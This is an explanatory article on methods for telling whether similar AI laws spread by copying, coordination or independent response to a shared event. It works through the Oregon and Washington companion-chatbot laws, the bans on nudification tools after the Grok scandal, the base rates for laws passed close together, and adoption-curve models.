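# How to tell policy diffusion from coordination when similar AI laws appear at nearly the same time

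## The competing explanations for similar laws

Governments often pass similar laws on artificial intelligence (AI) within months of one another. Sometimes each is reacting to the same event, sometimes one government copies another or fears losing business to it, and sometimes someone has planned the similarity in advance. Political scientists and sociologists have tried for decades to tell these explanations apart in the spread of pensions, smoking bans and investment treaties, and most of their vocabulary also applies to AI law.

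In March 2026 Oregon and Washington both enacted laws on companion chatbots, AI systems that hold continuing, personal conversations with their users. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027 and require operators to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to direct users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Lawyers and analysts explained the resemblance in at least three ways. Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), a law firm's client note, said the two states were "following California's lead", since California's governor had signed a companion chatbot law, SB 243, in 2025. Medeiros's *Pacific Northwest Leads On AI Companion Regulation* (2026) called the pair "a coordinated regional framework" but reported no contact between the two legislatures. MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot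 Legislation* (2026), an update from a company that tracks state bills, reported that lawmakers had heard from parents whose teenage children killed themselves after using such chatbots, which alone could have led each legislature to act independently.

So which was it: copying, a plan, or the same grief reaching two capitals? The resemblance between the laws fits all three.

### Independent response

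Independent response means that governments adopt similar laws without influencing one another. The cause is often a common shock, an event or new problem that reaches many governments at about the same time. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2004), in *Introduction*, a draft article on the worldwide spread of free markets and democracy, compared such a shock to a rain squall. Each person in the street decides alone to put up an umbrella, so a street full of open umbrellas is weak evidence that people influenced one another.

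People caught in the same rain may also respond differently. Someone athletic may run, someone without an umbrella may hold up a newspaper, and someone with time to spare may wait in a doorway. Independent governments likewise respond according to their means and institutions, so differences between two laws don't rule out a shared cause.

Braun and Gilardi (2006), in *Taking 'Galton's Problem' Seriously*, call a run of similar adoptions "spurious diffusion" when it looks like the result of influence but isn't. One of their examples is the spread of American legal style around the world, which Kelemen and Sibbitt attribute to economic liberalisation and political fragmentation inside each country. Braun and Gilardi also point out that this kind of explanation assumes the problem has something like one rational solution, because many governments would otherwise be unlikely to arrive at the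 same answer separately.

That assumption holds better for some parts of a law than for others. Sending a suicidal user to a crisis line is an obvious response, so two legislatures could easily think of it on their own. They are less likely to independently choose the same interval for reminders to minors. FPF's *The Rest of the West*, a privacy think tank's comparison of the three laws, shows that California and Oregon require a reminder every three hours, while Washington requires one every hour. Washington chose a different interval for the same problem, so the problem alone does not explain the choice of three hours. Oregon's figure probably came from California's law or from some text that both states used.

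### Diffusion and its mechanisms

Policy diffusion means that one government's choice changes the chance that another makes the same choice, without a joint plan. In *Introduction*, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) treat independence as the null hypothesis, the default that evidence of influence has to overturn. They accept that shocks matter, but argue that a government hit by a shock still has to decide what to do, and that it decides partly by looking at what others did.

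They distinguish four ways in which this happens, and each should leave its own kind of evidence.

Learning means adopting a policy because of evidence about how it worked elsewhere, so success in one place should raise the odds of adoption in others. *Methods for the analysis of policy interdependence* (Gilardi, 2012) describes a study of children's health insurance which found that American states were more likely to adopt another state's policy if it had raised insurance rates among poor children. California's chatbot law came into force on 1 January 2026 and Oregon's legislature passed its bill nine weeks later, on 5 March, which left very little time for results to appear. Oregon's legislators could still have learned political lessons. *What is new in the study of policy diffusion?* (Meseguer and Gilardi, 2009) suggests that governments may watch how a policy's sponsors fare in elections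 as well as what the policy achieves.

Emulation is adopting a policy because respected or similar governments have it, regardless of its results. Simmons and colleagues report that many countries ratified international treaties on welfare rights, but welfare spending rose afterwards only in the developed ones. The rest had accepted a norm they lacked the money to carry out. An AI law that creates duties for a regulator with no staff would be a similar case.

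In regulatory competition, governments change their rules in response to rivals' rules, to win or keep business, investment or market access. One study found that developing countries were much more likely to sign investment treaties once their main competitors for trade and investment had signed. It found no sign that countries were copying others in their region or others with the same language. Competition can also lead governments to adopt different rules.

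Coercion is the use of power by a stronger government or international body to get a weaker one to adopt a policy. Simmons and colleagues ask anyone who alleges coercion to identify the actor responsible, show that it wanted this policy, and show the channel through which it applied pressure. Even with this evidence, the policy may not have been coerced. Some governments accept loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) because they want the conditions, which give them political cover against opponents at home.

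A single policy can spread by several of these routes. Researchers who traced smoking bans through American cities found that cities learned from early adopters, competed with neighbours, imitated larger cities and were coerced by state governments.

Braun and Gilardi put independent and interdependent choices into one formula. Call the existing policy *i* and the new one *j*. Each has a payoff to the decision makers, in votes and in closeness to what they want (*Uᵢ* and *Uⱼ*), and each has an effectiveness between 0 and 1 (*m* for the old policy, *n* for the new). An attempt at reform succeeds with probability *p* and costs *C*, which includes the cost of searching for an alternative. Trying for change is then worth *pnUⱼ* + (1 − *p*)*mUᵢ* − *C*, and leaving things alone is worth *mUᵢ*. A government therefore moves when

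*nUⱼ* − *mUᵢ* > *C*/*p*

In an invented example, the new policy is worth 0.5 to a legislature, the old one is worth 0.3, and a bill has a one-half chance of passing. If the effort of drafting from scratch is 0.15, the right-hand side (effort divided by the chance of passing) is 0.3, and the legislature doesn't act because the gain is only 0.2. If it can adapt a neighbouring state's statute and the effort falls to 0.05, the right-hand side drops to 0.1 and the legislature pursues the bill. A teenager's death could also have led it to act, by making existing consumer law look ineffective and so lowering *m*, the value of the old policy. The roll-call vote would look the same whether the legislature was influenced by its neighbour or responded to the death on its own.

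### Where diffusion ends and coordination begins

Coordination means somebody planned the similarity. Governments may have agreed on it, or one organisation may have placed the same provisions in several legislatures.

Elkins and Simmons (2005), in *On Waves, Clusters, and Diffusion*, propose reserving the word "diffusion" for "uncoordinated interdependence". A reading note on the article, *Elkins et. al.: On Waves, Clusters and Diffusion* (2008), gives the fuller wording, in which governments "make their own decisions without cooperation or coercion" but "factor in the choices of other governments". Under this definition, coordination and similar domestic conditions are explanations for clustered reforms that are separate from diffusion.

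Restricting the term "diffusion" is useful because, if it covered every case in which many governments end up with the same policy, calling a cluster of laws diffusion would only restate that the laws are similar. The restriction also separates following a treaty from following another government's example. When two governments sign an agreement and then pass matching laws, both are carrying out that agreement, and neither was persuaded by the other's law.

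Other authors draw the boundary of diffusion differently, and they disagree most about whether it includes coercion. Elkins and Simmons's definition excludes it. A year later, Simmons and two other colleagues cited the article by Elkins and Simmons and called diffusion characteristically uncoordinated, but still listed coercion among its four mechanisms. Meseguer and Gilardi object that pressure from an international body "has nothing to do with diffusion", by which they mean countries influencing one another without any pressure. Gilardi (2012), in *Transnational diffusion*, agrees in principle, since a lender imposes conditions from above rather than as an equal, but covers coercion because so much of the literature does. Gilardi (2016) lists only learning, emulation and competition as agreed mechanisms.

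In *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*, Holzinger and Knill ask a wider question: why do policies converge, or become more alike over time? The reading note *Holzinger and Knill* (2009) lists the causes in their scheme as imposition, harmonisation, regulatory competition, transnational communication and independent problem-solving. Because imposition and harmonisation are separate causes in this scheme, nobody has to decide whether they count as diffusion. Researchers who study "policy transfer" are even less strict about the distinction. They use the term when one place uses policies, institutions or legal text from another, whether voluntarily or under pressure.

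International organisations are hard to place under any of these schemes because the same body can impose a policy in one country and only argue for it in another. Meseguer and Gilardi concede that telling the two apart is "far from easy". Networks of experts are also hard to classify. Elkins and Simmons count them as one route to coordination, whereas the 2006 article discusses them under learning and emulation. A group of AI policy specialists who advise several governments could therefore be classed as coordinators in one study and as a channel of ideas in another, for the same behaviour. When the explanation for two similar AI laws depends on such a group's role, describing what the group did (wrote the text, attached conditions, gave a talk) is more informative than arguing over the label.

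### Who coordinated, and how openly

Governments often coordinate in public by signing treaties, harmonising rules inside the European Union and agreeing on standards for bank capital, so the word "coordinated" usually shouldn't be taken as an accusation, though it often sounds like one. Data-protection laws became similar through harmonisation within international organisations, according to research that Gilardi summarises, while the office of the ombudsman spread because governments drew lessons from one another. If two AI laws match because both governments signed an agreement that said they should, the explanation is open coordination.

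Undisclosed coordination is a stronger claim. It needs evidence of the plan itself, because a public agreement would also be absent if the laws resulted from independent response or diffusion.

Someone outside government can also coordinate similar laws. Legislators in two states may accept the same draft from an advocacy group or trade association in good faith, a month apart, without either knowing that the other exists. A researcher who found no letters between the two legislatures might wrongly conclude that nobody had coordinated the laws. The outside drafter's records are more likely to show the coordination. Model bills, which are template laws written for legislators in several places to introduce, are the best-known form of this, and their sponsors often publish them.

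Laws can match in the same way without any plan if their drafters used a common source, which can be a text, a standard or an adviser. If a university publishes a sample definition of "companion chatbot" and five legislatures each find and use it independently, the five laws will agree closely on that definition. The matching words can't show whether anyone directed the drafters to the source, so that question needs separate evidence.

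### Galton's problem

In 1889 the statistician Francis Galton heard a paper at an anthropology conference that compared laws of marriage and descent across many societies. He asked how far the customs were independent, since some tribes might have taken theirs from a common source, making them "duplicate copies of the same original" (quoted in Gilardi). Researchers have since used the name "Galton's problem" for the possibility that cases that look like separate observations may be repeats of a single one.

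If nine states copy a clause from a tenth state's AI law, there may have been only one careful judgement that the rule is sound, plus nine decisions to trust it. Someone who favours the rule may mistakenly count ten separate judgements. Someone who suspects a plot may make the opposite error, because those nine acts of copying produce 45 pairs of matching laws (10 × 9 ÷ 2), which can look like evidence of many contacts between the states.

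A reader could make the second error with the Oregon and Washington laws, which resemble both each other and California's. If both states worked from California's text, their laws would be similar even if the two states had no contact. Only features that the two laws share, and that appear in neither California's law nor any other earlier text, could point to direct contact.

### The layers of a law

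A law seldom has a single history. Its topic, type of rule, particular clauses and date may each have come from a different source.

Gilardi reports a distinction between a "principle", a general guideline that leaves room for several designs, and a "model", one specific design. Chile's privatised pensions were a model that other countries could adopt with little change. Universal health coverage is a principle, and countries that share it end up with quite different systems. Another scheme distinguishes between changing the settings of an existing policy, introducing a new instrument, and changing how governments see the problem. Evidence that a principle spread is little help in determining where the settings came from.

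The chatbot laws come apart along these lines:

- **Topic.** Families' accounts of teenagers' deaths had reached state legislatures, so independent response is a live explanation for why both states took up companion chatbots at all.
- **Type of rule.** Oregon and Washington kept many of the core elements of California's law, FPF finds, including disclosures, protocols for self-harm and the right of individuals to sue. Borrowing from California explains that combination better than two separate inventions would.
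- **Clauses.** Here the two laws part company. Washington's definition, like California's, turns on what a chatbot is capable of. Oregon's turns on what the system actually does, as an earlier New York measure did. Washington alone extends its safety protocol to eating disorders. Two legislatures working from one agreed text would be unlikely to differ on the definition that decides which products the law covers.
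- **Date.** The shared start on 1 January 2027 looks striking until one notices that California's law also began on a 1 January. New Year's Day is a common choice.

Nothing in this list shows coordination, but suppose a trade association had sent both legislatures the same sentence exempting characters in video games. Each law would then be independent in its topic, borrowed in its structure and coordinated in one clause. The exemption would clearly be coordinated, but there would be no single answer for the law as a whole. Proof that the association wrote the exemption would not show that it wrote the suicide protocol or helped put chatbots on the agenda.

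### What each explanation predicts

The predictions below are tendencies, and several overlap. Those for learning, emulation, competition and coercion build on the tests that Simmons and colleagues propose; the others follow from the definitions. Coordination by an outside drafter and an undirected common source predict almost the same wording, so distinguishing them depends almost entirely on the documents.

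| Explanation | Timing | Order of adoption | Wording | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent response | A cluster soon after the shared event, spread out by legislative calendars | No consistent leader; places with the worst local problem tend to go first | Same topic, different phrasing, except where the problem dictates the answer | Hearings and memos about the event and local conditions, with little on other laws |
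| Learning | A delay long enough for results to appear | Successful policies gain followers, failures few | A borrowed design, with repairs to the parts that went badly | Evaluations of the earlier law, exchanges with officials who ran it |
| Emulation | Can be fast, since nobody waits for results | Prominent governments first, then their peers and admirers | Borrowed labels and structure, sometimes beyond the adopter's capacity to enforce | Appeals to leading governments, norms or expert opinion |
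| Regulatory competition | Soon after a rival's move | Through governments that compete for the same business | Similar burdens on firms; the text itself may differ | Arguments about investment, jobs and firms leaving |
| Coercion | Around loans, trade talks or applications for membership | Governments that depend on the stronger party | Close to the conditions that party set | Conditions, deadlines, correspondence with the stronger party |
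| Coordination among governments | A narrow window, or a shared deadline after an agreement | Nearly simultaneous, or in an agreed sequence | Shared text or agreed minimum rules | Treaties, minutes and joint statements; private correspondence if undisclosed |
| Coordination by an outside drafter | Follows the drafter's campaign | Wherever the drafter has willing sponsors | Close matches in particular clauses, odd details included | Drafts older than the bills, lobbying records, emails to sponsors |
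| Common source, use not directed | Any time after the source appears | No particular order | Each law closer to the source than to the other laws | Citations of the source, with no sign that its author promoted it |

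## How much coincidence in timing to expect

Some governments would pass similar AI laws in the same week even without any contact, because legislatures pass a lot of AI laws and tend to pass them in the same few months. The base rate is how often such coincidences would occur without contact. Until someone has estimated it, nobody can tell how strongly a close pair of dates suggests contact.

### Fixing the terms of the search

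The estimate depends on four choices, and an investigator should make all of them before looking for clusters:

1. Choose the topic. "AI" is too broad, because a ban on election deepfakes and a task force on AI in schools would both count. "Laws that require companion chatbots to identify themselves as machines" is narrow enough that two laws under it do the same thing.
2. Choose the population, meaning every government that could have acted, including those that did nothing. For US state laws in 2026 that is 46 legislatures. As Troutman Pepper Locke's *Key Takeaways on Proposed State AI and Privacy Laws* (2026) explains, Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas meet only every other year and sat out 2026.
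3. Choose which event to date: introduction, passage, signature or entry into force. Use the same one for every law.
4. Choose the time window, such as seven days or a month.

Setting the time window, the type of date and the topic before looking at the laws matters because a flexible search nearly always finds a cluster. Someone who notices two laws nine days apart and then chooses a ten-day window is guaranteed to find one. If the passage dates are far apart, the signing dates may be closer, and if those are also far apart, a slightly wider topic may bring in a third law with a closer date.

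Most investigations begin because somebody has already noticed a striking pair of laws, so investigators choose the topic and time window knowing about a match. The pair can still suggest both, but the test should then use other governments or other years, because the original pair can't also serve as confirmation.

### How many AI laws there are

More laws produce more coincidences, so the base rate depends on how many laws are counted, and counts differ widely. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) found 136 state AI laws among 1,136 bills by 21 November 2025, using a broad definition that includes study committees, budget items, self-driving cars and facial recognition. Of the 136 laws, 65 dealt with deepfakes and only 26 placed specific duties on private companies that develop or use AI. Two were Virginia laws signed in 2024, from a session that ran into 2025.

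MultiState later raised its total. Its *2025 State of State AI Policy* has 144 laws from 1,208 bills, and its tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, has 145. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, reported a count by New York University's Center on Technology Policy that lists data-centre laws separately. Gluck, Do and Rice (2025), in *The State of State AI*, counted only bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. They left out changes to criminal statutes, which probably removed many of the deepfake laws. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) gives a private-sector bill count from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which keeps its own database.

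| Count for 2025 | Bills introduced | Laws enacted |
|---|---|---|
| MultiState, to 21 November | 1,136 | 136 |
| MultiState, full year | 1,208 | 144 or 145 |
| Brennen, AI laws without data centres | not given | 159 |
| NCSL, private-sector bills only | 589 | not given |
| Gluck and colleagues, to October | 210 | about 9% of bills |

Counts that cover more than a year should be kept separate from annual counts. *Regulate, Promote, or Study?* (Langehennig and Roney, 2026) identified 3,124 AI bills in a corpus of about 1.45 million state bills, far more than the states introduce in a year. A quarter of the AI bills were purely procedural, setting up task forces, studies and reports. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) examined 276 state laws enacted from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 33, in 12 states, specifically regulated AI developers or deployers.

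The figures for 2026 have the same problem. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) listed 1,561 bills from 45 states by March. The same month, Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) cited a count of just over 800 from NCSL's tracker, covering 44 states and Washington, D.C. Brennen counted 109 enacted laws in 29 states by 1 July, compared with 121 in 39 states by the same date in 2025. The 2026 count is too low for the whole year because California's legislature passes many of its AI bills at the end of the summer, as it did again in 2026 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026).

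None of these trackers is wrong, but a list like Hayden's 33 laws is a better starting point for asking whether states coordinated their rules for AI companies. In MultiState's list of 136, the relevant cases are hard to pick out among budget items and deepfake offences.

### The arithmetic of close pairs

A set of *n* laws contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 136 laws make 9,180. Suppose that each law's date is equally likely to fall anywhere in a period of *T* days, whatever the dates of the others. The chance that two given laws fall within *d* days of each other is then

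2*d*/*T* − (*d*/*T*)²

The first term covers the *d* days on either side of a law. The second is a small correction for laws near the start or end of the period, because some of those days fall outside it.

With a window of seven days and a period of 365, the chance for each pair is 3.8 per cent, which gives about 349 close pairs among the 9,180. But legislatures don't spread their work over the whole year. If all 136 dates fall in a 150-day session, the chance rises to 9.1 per cent and the expected number to about 837. So more than 800 pairs of AI laws could fall within a week of each other in a single year even if every state ignored the others.

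The formula assumes continuous time. Counting in whole calendar days instead raises both totals by about 7 per cent. The totals also include pairs of laws from the same state, which are not evidence of contact between governments. A governor who signs 20 AI bills on one day creates 190 such pairs, so the count should exclude them.

The definition of an AI law matters even more here. Hayden's 33 laws make 528 pairs. If the laws' dates fell at random over three years, only about seven of those pairs would be within a week of each other.

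Most of the 837 pairs would also be unrelated in content, so they would not look suspicious. A more useful calculation uses one law from each state, all on the same topic, again over 150 days.

| Laws on the topic | Pairs | Expected pairs within seven days | Chance of at least one such pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.09 | 9% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.27 | 25% |
| 6 | 15 | 1.4 | 80% |
| 12 | 66 | 6.0 | over 99.9% |

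With 12 laws, it would be surprising if no two fell within a week of each other. Under the same assumptions, the 14 companion-chatbot laws that Brennen counted by July 2026 would give about eight pairs within a week of each other. The 9 per cent in the top row applies only if someone named the two states before seeing the dates. Even then, a one-in-eleven coincidence is weak evidence of coordination.

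Searching many topics further raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose an analyst divides AI law into 20 topics and tests each for unusual clustering, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm on each. If the topics are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Twenty is a modest number, given that MultiState sorts its bills into dozens of subtopics. The analyst can avoid the problem by testing a single topic chosen in advance, or cut the false-alarm rate for each topic to 0.25 per cent, which keeps the overall chance just under 5 per cent.

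Likewise, an analyst who looks through a whole session for its busiest week has in effect tested every week in it. Statisticians account for this with a scan statistic. They slide a window of fixed length along the calendar, record the largest number of events it contains, and ask how large that maximum would usually be by chance.

The adjustment can be big. Take 12 laws in a 150-day session again. The chance that four or more of them fall in one particular week, named beforehand, is about 1 in 580. The chance that four or more fall in *some* seven-day stretch of the session is about 12 per cent, roughly 70 times higher. These figures come from a standard approximation for the chance that some window holds at least *k* of *n* events:

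(*k*/*w* − *n* − 1)*b* + 2*B*

Here *w* is the window's share of the whole period, *b* is the chance that exactly *k* events fall in one fixed window, and *B* is the chance that *k* or more do. For five laws in a week, the probability drops to about 1 per cent, so a cluster of that size would deserve an explanation, though four might well be luck.

### Legislative calendars and starting dates

Even within a session, bill introductions cluster at the start. LexisNexis' *States Continue to Focus on AI Early in 2026* (2026) reported that lawmakers in 19 states had filed more than 150 AI bills by 13 January. Some of these were old bills. MultiState notes that 21 of the 44 states that began the second year of a two-year session in 2026 do not carry unfinished bills over, so sponsors there had to reintroduce bills that died in 2025. A tracker that dates bills by introduction will therefore show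 a burst across many states in January, even though the sponsors may have written their bills a year earlier.

Deadlines within the session also cause bunching. California's fiscal committees had until 15 May 2026 to release bills introduced in their own house, and LexBlog (2026) reported that 17 of the privacy and AI bills it was following advanced in the rush to meet that deadline. Colorado's legislature passed a chatbot bill and two bills on AI in health care shortly before adjourning for the year.

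The end of a session matters most because many bills pass then. Washington's 2026 session opened on 12 January with a limit of 60 days, so it had to finish by 12 March. Oregon's opened on 2 February with a limit of 35 days, so it had to finish by 8 March. If each legislature was equally likely to pass a given bill on any of its last ten days, the chance that the two bills passed within a week of each other would be about 75 per cent, compared with 9 per cent under the uniform assumption. The close timing of the two states' chatbot laws is roughly what we would expect from their calendars without any contact between the legislatures.

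Starting dates are even weaker evidence, because so many laws take effect on 1 January. The compliance website AI Law Tracker lists 1 January 2026 as the starting date for Illinois's law on AI in employment. California's unrelated chatbot law took effect the same day. A match on an unusual date, such as 17 October, would be better evidence, but an investigator would still have to check whether each state's constitution or usual practice had produced it.

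Legislative calendars can spread coordinated laws apart in time as well as bunch independent ones together. If legislators in Texas and Oklahoma agreed in February 2026 to pass the same law, Oklahoma could act that spring, but Texas would ordinarily have to wait until 2027. A one-year gap between two laws is therefore poor evidence that their sponsors never spoke.

A simulation can take all this into account. It keeps each state's real number of laws on the topic but draws their dates at random from the days on which that state passed laws of any kind. It does this 10,000 times, recording the largest cluster each time, to find how often chance produces one as large as the real one. The dates should come from each state's own record because states differ so much in output. FiscalNote's *2026 States Session Recap Report* (2026) shows that New Jersey had 9,742 bills introduced on all subjects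 by mid-August, more than four times Virginia's total. If only 3 per cent of the simulated histories contain a cluster as large as the real one, calendars and luck are a poor explanation for it. The result would not show whether the cause was copying, coordination, or an event that affected every state at once.

### Testing for a common shock: the rules on "nudification" tools

When similar laws appear too close together for legislative calendars or chance to explain, the cause may still be a common shock. In early 2026, several governments adopted or proposed rules against "nudification" tools, which use AI to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. These rules are a good case for testing the common-shock explanation.

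The test begins by dating the event from evidence other than the laws. Here the event was the use of Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, to undress people in photographs. Sumsub's *EU Plans Prohibition of AI Nudification Tools After Grok Scandal* (2026) dates the discovery that Grok would do this to 2025 and cites an estimate of 3 million sexualised images. Most of the official reaction came in January 2026. NYU Stern's *The Grok Nudify Controversy* reports that Indonesia and Malaysia restricted access to Grok over the weekend of 10 January. On 12 January Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, wrote to a fellow member of parliament that the matter was urgent, according to IAPP's *Pressure on Grok mounts after UK speeds up sexual deepfake ban*. Within days, members of the European Parliament called for a ban, according to Werner's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’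 Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026).

Governments on two continents reacted within about ten days. They didn't need a shared plan to do so, because they had all seen the same images on the same platform.

It is harder to find out what each government had already started. In June 2025 the United Kingdom enacted an offence of creating or requesting fake intimate images of an adult without consent, but according to a Law Gazette article, it had no legal effect until 6 February 2026. An analyst who dates laws by entry into force will count the offence as a response to the January scandal, while one who dates them by passage will place it seven months before. The scandal can't have caused the offence, but it may well have ended the delay in bringing it into force.

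Britain had also announced its ban on the tools themselves earlier, on 18 December 2025, as part of a strategy to halve violence against women and girls, according to IWF's *UK to ban deepfake AI 'nudification' apps* (2025). Crowell's *UK Regulators Move to Curb AI Nudification Tools* reports that in January ministers said they would move quickly and add the ban to the Crime and Policing Bill, which was already before parliament. Again, the scandal seems to have affected the pace more than the decision.

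The European Union's case could mislead an analyst in the opposite direction. Its ban is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's AI Act. The Commission proposed the package on 19 November 2025 to reduce costs for business, according to Loeb & Loeb's *States Forging Ahead With New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition* (2026). The ban came later, so anyone who used the package's date would wrongly conclude that the EU acted before the outcry. The Parliament and the member states' governments provisionally agreed on the ban in May 2026, as Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) reports, and it began to apply on 2 December. Michael McNamara, one of the members of the Parliament responsible for the file, told Euronews (2026) that there was a perceived gap in the law and that the Omnibus was "an opportunity to address that".

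Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* explains that the EU's Digital Services Act could apply to Grok, because Grok was part of a large platform, but not to a separate nudification app. This gap gave European lawmakers their own reason to want a new rule, whatever the UK was doing, which strengthens the case that they acted independently.

American states had acted earlier still, and legislatures had been dealing with the problem for some time before Grok made it notorious. MultiState's list for 2025 includes a Texas law, HB 581, that requires age checks on websites offering tools to make sexual material harmful to minors, and allows those tools to use only the face and body of a consenting adult as a source. The list also includes a California law, AB 621, that makes services liable if they knowingly or recklessly help deepfake pornography sites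 operate.

A list of governments that reacted leaves out those that could have reacted but didn't. Crowell notes that many countries, including Australia, had criticised Grok when only Indonesia and Malaysia had suspended it. Governments that acted also chose different remedies. StartupNiti, a business website, reports in *EU bans AI nudification apps, delays high-risk AI enforcement to 2027* that India's rules of February 2026 do not ban nudification tools but require platforms to remove the images within three hours. Such differences are compatible with a common shock.

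Britain and the EU are harder to separate, since both chose to ban the tools. The British announcement came about a month before the calls in the European Parliament, long enough for one to have influenced the other, but the dates can't show whether that happened or whether the bans were coordinated. The two may also have shared advocates. Child Helpline International's *EU Agrees to Ban AI Nudifying Tools and AI-Generated CSAM* credits the EU ban to "intense and sustained advocacy by child rights organisations". If the same organisations also pressed ministers in London for the same clause, coordination by an outside drafter would be a serious possibility for that clause.

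The dates could still show how much difference the scandal made. An investigator could choose a list of governments in advance, such as the members of the G20, and count their new measures against nudification tools in the six months before January 2026 and in each of the two six-month periods after it. If the scandal mainly brought forward measures that were already on their way, a lull should follow the burst, because governments that would have acted in late 2026 will already have done so. If it persuaded governments to act when they would otherwise have done nothing, there should be no lull.

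## What the order and speed of adoption can show

Counting close dates leaves out the order in which governments adopted a law and whether adoption sped up as more of them joined. Political scientists have studied the order of adoption since the 1960s. Many try to distinguish influence from outside pressure by the shape of the adoption curve, which shows how many governments had adopted a policy by each date.

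### The shape of the curve

If governments copy one another, adoption starts slowly because there are few examples to copy, speeds up as examples accumulate, and slows again when few governments are left to adopt. A graph of total adoptions over time then looks like a stretched S. If governments are responding to something outside the group, such as a disaster or a federal order, adoption is fastest at the start, so the graph climbs steeply and then flattens.

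The Bass model, which Frank Bass published in 1969 to forecast sales of consumer goods, allows for both. Write *F*(*t*) for the share of eventual adopters that have acted by time *t*. Among governments that have yet to adopt, the rate of adoption is

*a* + *bF*(*t*)

Here *a* stands for outside influence, which stays constant, and *b* for influence from earlier adopters, which increases as their share grows. With *a* = 0.018 and *b* = 0.625, the rate is under 2 per cent a year at first and about 33 per cent a year once half the eventual adopters have acted.

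Boushey (2012), in *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory and the Diffusion of Innovations*, fitted the model to 81 policies that spread among the American states and used four as illustrations. The last column below follows from the estimates.

| Policy | *a* | *b* | Years until half of eventual adopters have acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorcycle helmet laws, 1967–85 | 0.31 | 0.96 | 1.3 |
| Amber Alerts for abducted children, 1999–2006 | 0 | 3.01 | 1.3, if one state in 48 starts with the policy |
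| Charter school laws, 1991–2004 | 0.018 | 0.625 | 5.6 |
| Restaurant smoking bans, 1981–2000 | 0.014 | 0.19 | about 13 |

If nobody has adopted at the start, the time to the halfway point is ln(2 + *b*/*a*)/(*a* + *b*). This gives ln(5.05)/1.27, or 1.3 years, for helmet laws and ln(36.7)/0.643, or 5.6 years, for charter schools. The formula fails for Amber Alerts because *a* is zero, which means adoption would never begin, so the calculation has to assume a first adopter.

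Helmet laws and Amber Alerts reach the halfway point equally fast, although the estimates point to outside pressure for helmet laws and copying for Amber Alerts. Speed alone therefore can't distinguish the two causes. The curves do differ in shape. After six months the helmet curve is at 18 per cent and the Amber Alert curve at 9, and after two years they are at 74 and 90. But Boushey had only the year of each adoption, so the data can't show the difference at six months.

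The helmet result does match the history, because the federal government put strong outside pressure on states by tying highway money to helmet laws. Across three policies that the federal government pushed with mandates or large grants, the mean *a* was 0.24, compared with 0.02 for all 81 policies. (One table in the article misprints the overall mean as 0.22, but the text and a later table both have 0.02.) The sample is small, as Boushey acknowledges, and it includes the helmet laws.

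The estimates are also less reliable than they look. The 0.19 for smoking bans has a standard error of 0.12, so the true value could plausibly be zero. The fitted number of states that eventually adopt helmet laws is 52.6, which is more than the 50 that exist. Boushey also dropped a large group of policies because the procedure could find no estimates for them, mostly where long gaps separated the adoptions, so the 81 that remain are the ones that suit a smooth curve.

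### Why the curve cannot convict

The estimates describe when governments acted. Calling *a* "outside influence" and *b* "influence from earlier adopters" is an interpretation, and a planned campaign can produce the same timing as either.

If an advocacy group sends one draft law to forty legislatures in the same January and many pass it within months, the fitted *a* will be high, just as it would be after a disaster. If the group instead has two employees who work on one state at a time and hire more people as they win, adoptions will start slowly and then accelerate, so *b* will be high even if no legislator ever looked at another state's law. Both cases are coordination by an outside drafter, and the model has no term for that. Boushey mentions a real example close to the second case, in which states passed child abuse reporting laws in quick succession because a professional network of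 advocates circulated a model law.

An S-shaped curve can arise without a campaign. Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001) point out in *Medical Innovation Revisited* that it can come from differences among the adopters. If the price of a product falls steadily and the most that buyers will pay follows a bell curve, a few people buy early, most buy in the middle and a few hold out, even if no one influences anyone else. Similarly, if public worry about chatbots rises steadily and legislatures differ in how much worry it takes to make them act, the total number of laws over time could follow an S-shaped curve.

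Van den Bulte and Lilien re-examined a famous study of contagion, the spread of behaviour from person to person. In the 1950s, Coleman, Katz and Menzel tracked when doctors in four small Illinois cities adopted tetracycline, a new antibiotic. Their study became a standard example of an innovation spreading through professional contacts. The reanalysis covered 121 doctors over 17 months and used four measures of a doctor's exposure to colleagues who already prescribed the drug. At first, all four predicted adoption. The odds of adopting were two to three times as high for doctors with the most exposure as for those with none.

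Van den Bulte and Lilien then added the number of advertising pages that the manufacturers had bought in three medical magazines, letting the effect of each month's advertising fade by a quarter per month. The contagion effect was no longer statistically significant on any of the four measures. Adoption was instead predicted by the advertising of Lederle, the first company to sell the drug, whose first-year budget allowed 105 mailings to every doctor in the United States.

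This reanalysis also has a weakness. Its advertising figure changed from month to month but was the same for every doctor, and it rose almost in step with the number of adopters, which made the effects of the two hard to separate statistically. Van den Bulte and Lilien accept that they could have missed subtle contagion. Still, the doctors' own accounts give some support to their reading. Asked what first interested them in the drug, 57 per cent named a sales representative and 7 per cent a colleague. Colleagues mattered more at the end, when 28 per cent of doctors named one as their last source of information before adopting.

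Contagion does not always disappear when researchers control for marketing. *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption*, a study of physicians in Manhattan, found a contagion effect that persisted after controls for time, individual salespeople, other marketing and local conditions. Marketing is therefore a rival explanation to measure in each case. For AI laws, the equivalent of Lederle's advertising is lobbying and advocacy. To attribute adoption to copying between states, researchers need a record of how much lobbying and advocacy each legislature received, and when.

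### Following each government year by year

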